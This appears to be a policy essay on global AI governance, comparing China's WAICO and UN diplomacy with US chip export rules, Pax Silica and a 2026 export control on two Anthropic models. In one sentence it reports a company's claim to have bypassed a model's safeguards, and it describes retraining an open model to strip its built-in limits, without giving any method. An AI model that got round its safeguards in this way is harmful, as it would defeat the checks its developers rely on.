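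China's advantages in WAICO come from hosting it and from having more AI expertise and technology than most members. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai, and its functions include aligning members' governance rules and technical standards. SESEC points out that most members have limited technological capabilities. A government with two AI specialists can vote against a Chinese draft on how to test models, but it will struggle to write a rival draft. WAICO is also supposed to match supply with demand among its members, and China would be the main supplier of AI. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or simply spread Chinese-led standards.

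WAICO's members will pay dues according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has ten classes and another for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's development and ability to pay, so dues should stay low for poor members. But WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese cloud company could therefore help fund a body that advises governments on cloud services. The Council has not yet written the financial regulations that might prevent this.

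Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day issue legally binding rules on AI, which he says the UN's initiatives cannot do. The functions he lists offer only modest support for this, since they are mainly to coordinate, share, promote and cooperate. None of the four purposes he lists mentions human rights, though one promises "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. The UN resolution has more language on human rights that citizens can quote.

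### The case against China's diplomacy

Basu argues that China's UN diplomacy and its technical help are parts of one strategy, in which the technology adds to China's material power and the diplomacy makes its politics respectable. Chinese companies have sold telecoms networks, facial recognition systems and other infrastructure across Asia, Africa and Latin America. According to Basu, these sales give Beijing leverage over how countries use the equipment and which standards govern it, and the systems have allegedly contained back doors for espionage. Training programmes and cooperation centres extend that reach. At the UN and through WAICO, Chinese diplomats build support for the view that AI governance should entrench state control and put individual liberties second.

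He expects WAICO to connect the two, with members first agreeing on positions and then taking them to the UN together. This is plausible because small delegations often need allies, and a common position would be worth more to China than any single vote in the WAICO Council.

Censorship is a more direct worry. Basu warns that a language model from a Chinese company "might automatically censor content" that supports liberal norms such as the right to protest, wherever it runs. If a school in Nairobi adopted such a model, a pupil who asked about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 might get an evasive answer. No Kenyan official would have decided that, and the teacher might never notice. Importing another government's limits on speech would do little to give a country an equal voice.

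Some Chinese scholars describe the competition openly. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, for example, urges China to compete for influence in third countries. His advice does not prove what the government intends, but it makes official claims of pure generosity harder to take at face value.

Basu shows that Chinese companies have a large presence in the South's infrastructure, but he offers much less evidence that this presence changes how governments vote or regulate. He notes that internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread mainly because of domestic politics, and that governments are not necessarily copying China. His examples include India and Indonesia, both democracies.

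### What the replies establish

One reply is that developing countries take only what they want from China. Basu concedes much of this. He expects few governments to adopt China's position wholesale, and says many are open to its stress on public order but also value human rights safeguards. Kenya and Brazil, for example, seem not to have picked a side. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, joined the G7's discussions at Évian in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement a month later.

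Defenders of China also say that every donor seeks influence. Basu writes that the United States shaped internet governance to reflect democratic values and to benefit Western companies. The two powers also use the same diplomatic tools. The ITU records that the United States and Morocco launched a UN Group of Friends on AI for sustainable development six months before China and Zambia launched theirs. This fairly answers the claim that only China has motives, but it does not protect a journalist whose government buys a surveillance system from either country. Competition does help, because a ministry with two offers can ask for better terms. Basu says that Chinese equipment is often cheaper and easier to deploy than Western equipment, which is a good reason to include it in the bidding.

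Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China was proposing, but this is now out of date. AsiaOne confirms that no country had formally announced its membership of WAICO before the July ceremony. Dozens have signed since, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which are large enough to have stayed away with little consequence. Basu's broader point, that the South has not accepted China's vision as a whole, still holds, because many governments have not signed and signing so far commits a government to little. Once the organisation is running, its members' votes on AI at the UN will be a far better test of China's influence than their attendance in Shanghai.

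### Promises and delivery

Fu told the Group of Friends that China leads "not only" with initiatives but "also with actions". He said that in the ten months after the resolution, China held two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, for a little over 180 participants from more than 40 countries, or only about four people per country. A seminar where officials exchange experience can be useful, but it won't teach someone to evaluate a model or run a data centre. Fu gave no figures for what the participants went on to do.

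China and Zambia also sent a questionnaire to UN members and international organisations in April 2025, asking what they wanted from the group. This was a sensible way to begin, and more consultation than many aid programmes offer, but it also shows that the work was still at an early stage.

Basu mentions two more permanent projects, a China-BRICS AI centre in Shanghai and an AI innovation centre run with Laos, both meant to help build infrastructure and train people. He does not give the number of people trained or the amount of computing power provided, which would show whether these centres matter. Fu did not give a monetary figure for China's help either. WAICO does not yet provide an answer, because its Council has not set members' dues. China said in November that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, so its first budget will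 be worth reading closely.

By these measures, China has been much better at founding institutions than at documenting what they deliver. The same is true of the UN, whose $3 billion fund was still a proposal in September, but the UN has less money and more governments to persuade.

### Capacity from open-weight models

China's largest contribution may have come from its companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others release many of their models with open weights, so a university in Dakar can run one on its own or rented machines and train it further on Wolof, Senegal's most widely spoken language. The university does not need a subscription or a place in a Chinese seminar. If relations with Beijing worsen, the developer cannot switch off a copy the university already has.

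China's diplomacy supports this kind of sharing in general terms. WAICO's functions include building an open-source ecosystem, and Resolution 78/311 notes both the benefits and the risks of open models. But neither requires companies to publish anything, and a developer that releases one model openly can keep the next one closed.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese models reach people in poorer countries. Microsoft's report on AI use in the second half of 2025 estimated that use of DeepSeek was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Much of that use could be people talking to a free chatbot, which gives them access to AI but adds little to their country's ability to build or control it. Countries gain that ability when local engineers adapt a model and keep it running, which requires chips, electricity and salaries that a free model does not provide.

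Open weights also weaken the censorship objection without removing it. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons, and released the result. Anyone with the same skills can do this or use a non-Chinese model. But a ministry with no specialists will probably use the model with whatever limits its developer put in.

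A good free model has probably done more for people who want to build with AI than two seminars could. But officials who have to regulate AI need skills they cannot get by downloading a model, such as testing it for dangerous behaviour or drafting a procurement contract. These skills still depend on patient teaching, and China's published record is thinnest there.

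## Why the United States rejects UN-centred governance, and what it offers instead

The United States took AI to the UN General Assembly before China did. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American text, Resolution 78/265, without a vote and with more than 120 co-sponsors. The draft, *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), stresses the urgency of supporting developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in forums on AI governance. It calls on states to help poorer countries with infrastructure, data, computing resources and regulation, without specifying an amount of money. It also calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law.

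In September 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced a partnership with eight technology companies, which promised more than $100 million in AI tools, computing credits, training and local datasets for developing countries. But the Biden administration was also preparing to limit how much computing power most of those countries could buy.

### The chip caps of January 2025

A week before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The rule was meant to keep the largest AI systems in the United States and allied countries, and to stop advanced chips from reaching China through third countries.

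| Tier | Countries | Terms for buying advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom | No national cap |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia | A licence for large orders, and a national cap up to the end of 2027 |
| Third | China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes, including DR Congo and Venezuela | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

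The standard cap for a country in the second tier was 790 million units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100, then the usual chip for training large models, scores about 15,800, so the cap was roughly 50,000 H100s. In 2024, the AI company xAI installed twice that number at one site in Memphis. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the cap.

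At around $30,000 a chip, 50,000 H100s would have cost $1.5 billion, half of what the UN hopes to raise for AI capacity in the developing world. India might have reached the 50,000-chip ceiling, but Kenya was never likely to. For most poor countries, the harm was mainly to their status, because a foreign government had ranked them without consulting them. No developing country was in the first tier, and DR Congo, despite its cobalt, was in the third.

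The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, still cites it as a mistake the administration corrected. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said the rule had "prevented AI exports" and put India in a second tier. The rule did put India in a second tier, but it capped exports there rather than banning them.

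### The administration's case against the UN

In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert central control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. That autumn, the US government told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that such efforts were "counterproductive".

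Kratsios gave a fuller explanation in New Delhi, arguing that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. In his view, international efforts are either symbolic or take away countries' self-determination. He said a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". He also said the UN's Global Dialogue was among the forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear".

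Much of this would appeal to governments such as Nigeria's, which resents a debate driven by fear, and India's, which wants to shape its own AI. But few governments in the South conclude that the UN should stay out of AI governance. The BRICS leaders, for example, want both national sovereignty and a central role for the UN, probably because weaker states often see international rules as protection from stronger states.

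The administration also objects that AI governance falls outside the UN's mandate. In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the members of the Scientific Panel. According to the UN, the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the organisation to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP (2026) names her as Lauren Lovelace and reports that she also refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

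The United States lost the vote 117 to 2, and its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside China and Russia. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian expert on the list, not to the UN's role.

Lovelace's objection is weak against the panel, which can't regulate anyone and has as many American members as Chinese ones. It is stronger as a prediction about the UN, because Guterres's call in November for a testing regime suggests that Washington was right to expect the UN's ambitions to grow. But Guterres can only propose such a regime, and the United States could decline to join it.

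The policy may also help China. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a goal, but *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the American think tank CSIS, observes that Kratsios chose to minimise the role of these bodies instead of leading in them. The United States still sent a White House adviser to the Dialogue in Geneva, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner and colleagues.

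### The argument for starting with a few

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a case against a UN-centred system that does not depend on Kratsios's view of the risks. They call a central body premature because they think AI changes too quickly for one institution to keep up, whereas several overlapping groups can try different approaches and carry on if one of them fails. They point to the internet, which has no central governing body and runs on standards from a loose collection of organisations.

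A few like-minded governments can also agree on more than 193 states can, because each additional state leaves less that everyone accepts. Kerry and colleagues would therefore begin with the states whose agreement is essential and add others later. For military AI, those states are the United States and China, since no wider consensus is possible without them. A similar argument applies to testing the most capable models, because only a few companies build them. The UN's slow progress towards setting up its panel and dialogue supports this view.

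The usual reply is that excluded states have little reason to comply. Their compliance hardly matters for a rule that binds only a few laboratories, but it is important for controls on chips, which pass through ports, resellers and data centres in many countries. The United States already plans to fund a digital platform for tracking and clearing shipments of chips and minerals, starting in Panama. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the tracking data could help enforce export controls. The second phase would include Indonesia, which has not joined the American initiative behind the project. Indonesian officials would then be helping to enforce restrictions they had no part in writing, and they could reasonably ask for something in return.

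Kerry and colleagues accept part of this. They want poorer countries to have more access to the bodies that write technical standards, partly because the standards would otherwise lack legitimacy. But working outwards from a core group disadvantages countries that join late, because the first members have usually settled the text by then. In November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). If the declaration becomes the basis for wider rules, African and Latin American governments will again be joining a text that others wrote.

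### What the United States offers

The American alternative to global governance is largely a sales programme backed by public finance. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump launched in July 2025, promotes the "full AI technology stack" of chips, data centres, models and applications, sold as a package. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced more help for buyers. The US development finance agency, the Export-Import Bank, two other American agencies and a new World Bank fund have started AI programmes to help developing countries pay, though he gave no total for the money. A Tech Prosperity Corps, modelled on the Peace Corps, will send volunteers to help public services use the technology. A National Champions Initiative is meant to include partner countries' own companies in the packages.

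This answers a real need, because Kratsios is right that poor countries face two extra barriers, finance and technical skill. He also promised countries control of their AI infrastructure, saying that American companies can build it and then "it's yours".

American strategists describe the advantages of these exports differently. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, recommends concentrating on American cloud services and models, partly because Washington can restrict cloud access as needed and partly because customers find it hard to switch once they have built on a supplier's systems. A country that owns its data centre and runs an open model on it would be much less exposed to these risks than one that rents both from an American company, so the terms of each contract matter more than whether the product is marketed as "sovereign".

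They also suggest that Washington ask in return for alignment on export controls, security standards for data centres, and the removal of Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. This was advice, not policy, but it gives an idea of what other governments might have to accept. Chinese cloud providers in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40% less than American ones, according to Lu and Winter-Levy, so a government that stopped using them could face higher bills as well as the cost of replacing equipment.

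### Pax Silica and the 35-nation statement

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the diplomatic side of the offer. It aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and data centres for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration at the start, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank. Ten more partners joined at a summit in June 2026, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan. That brought the total to 24, and by August it was 25. No African state was among the seven founders or the ten that joined in June.

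In the declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full, the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access" to the full range of AI technology for trusted partners. In return, they seek to build only networks and data centres free from control by "countries or entities of concern". They also intend to cooperate on investment security and on protecting sensitive technology. The declaration is not binding, so it gives members few obligations or rights.

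Pax Silica does not give its members a vote. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, called it flexible and "a two-way street" whose members can help shape its priorities, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). Bean describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which the United States makes a separate agreement with each partner. This suits countries that have something the United States wants, such as Panama with its canal or Chile with its minerals. A small island state would have little to bargain with and no bloc to vote with. WAICO's voting rules would be better for small members.

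Pax Silica had delivered little by mid-2026. Helberg cited a $50 million package for the Panama platform, a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University and an economic zone in the Philippines. (Bean puts the Panama request at $50 billion, but the State Department's funding notice, as Tanner and colleagues describe it, caps each agreement at $50 million.) Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible outcomes and no clear public-private partnerships. The Panama money is about a sixtieth of the UN's $3 billion target, but Washington has at least invited applications for it.

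The June summit also produced the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is only about a page long. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", want to expand access to computing power, and will explore jointly exporting AI technology to partner countries. They do not mention developing countries, human rights or a fund.

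Although the US government rejects global governance, this document sets out a shared view of how states ought to regulate AI. It is not binding, and most UN member states have not signed it. The administration evidently objects to forums whose membership it cannot choose, rather than to international norms as such.

### What partners can buy, and for how long

Older American controls remained after the Diffusion Rule ended. In 2025, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Central Asia, much of the Middle East and some other countries, such as Vietnam. India, Indonesia and most of Africa and Latin America fell outside that requirement, unless the buyer was owned by a company based in China or another restricted country. A university in Nairobi could therefore order the same Nvidia chips as one in Toronto, if it had the money and electricity. In March 2026, the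 Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements "yet".

Access to models is normally even wider. Kratsios says that more than three quarters of the leading American AI platforms' billion users are outside the United States. In June 2026, those users learned that their access could end quickly.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were subject to export controls. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). The order covered everyone outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Fortune (2026). In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all users but kept its older models available. The Commerce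 Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The order may have had a good safety reason. If a model can help people carry out cyberattacks, someone should be able to stop its release, and many advocates of AI governance have asked for that power. But one government made the decision for the whole world. Members of Pax Silica lost access along with everyone else, so being trusted partners did not protect them or give them a say in it.

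Cameron Kerry argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy". He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance damaged foreign trust in American technology companies, and he expects similar damage now. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that the cutoff showed the thinking behind the exports programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

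The evidence of harm is weaker than the language used to describe it. Kerry cites a European commissioner who called the cutoff "another wake-up call", and complaints from foreign diplomats that predate it. He also counts 46 countries with publicly funded projects for sovereign AI, but many of these must have started before June. He quotes no buyer in a developing country. Ten new partners still joined at the Pax Silica summit on 25 and 26 June, while the controls were in force, though a government gives up very little by signing. Whether ministries now insist on a second supplier, or on models they can run themselves, would be a better measure of trust.

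The episode also changed what Washington was offering. At the G7 summit in mid-June, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that access would then become a privilege. Such a scheme could prevent another sudden cutoff for the countries in it, but it could also bring back the Diffusion Rule's tiers for those left out, this time for models as well as chips.

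### Kazakhstan on both lists

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Neither side appears to have treated this as a betrayal, and the texts don't require members of one to renounce the other. Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China and wants American chips, so belonging to both is a sensible way to keep its options open.

Lu and Winter-Levy had advised Washington to tolerate this kind of hedging. They argued that if the United States refused to share a market with Chinese companies, it might lose Indonesia and Nigeria and be left with small states such as Costa Rica or Uruguay. Indonesia has since signed up to WAICO while remaining on the American list for the second phase of the shipping platform.

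Governments can easily sign both texts while they require so little. Conflict is likely to come when a government buys technology. If Kazakhstan accepted a data centre from a Chinese state-owned company through WAICO, the United States could object that a country of concern controlled it, and an American supplier might then need a licence that officials were reluctant to give. Kazakhstan was among the countries that needed a licence for advanced chips under the 2025 rules. It is also not among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, whose members deal with the most sensitive technology.
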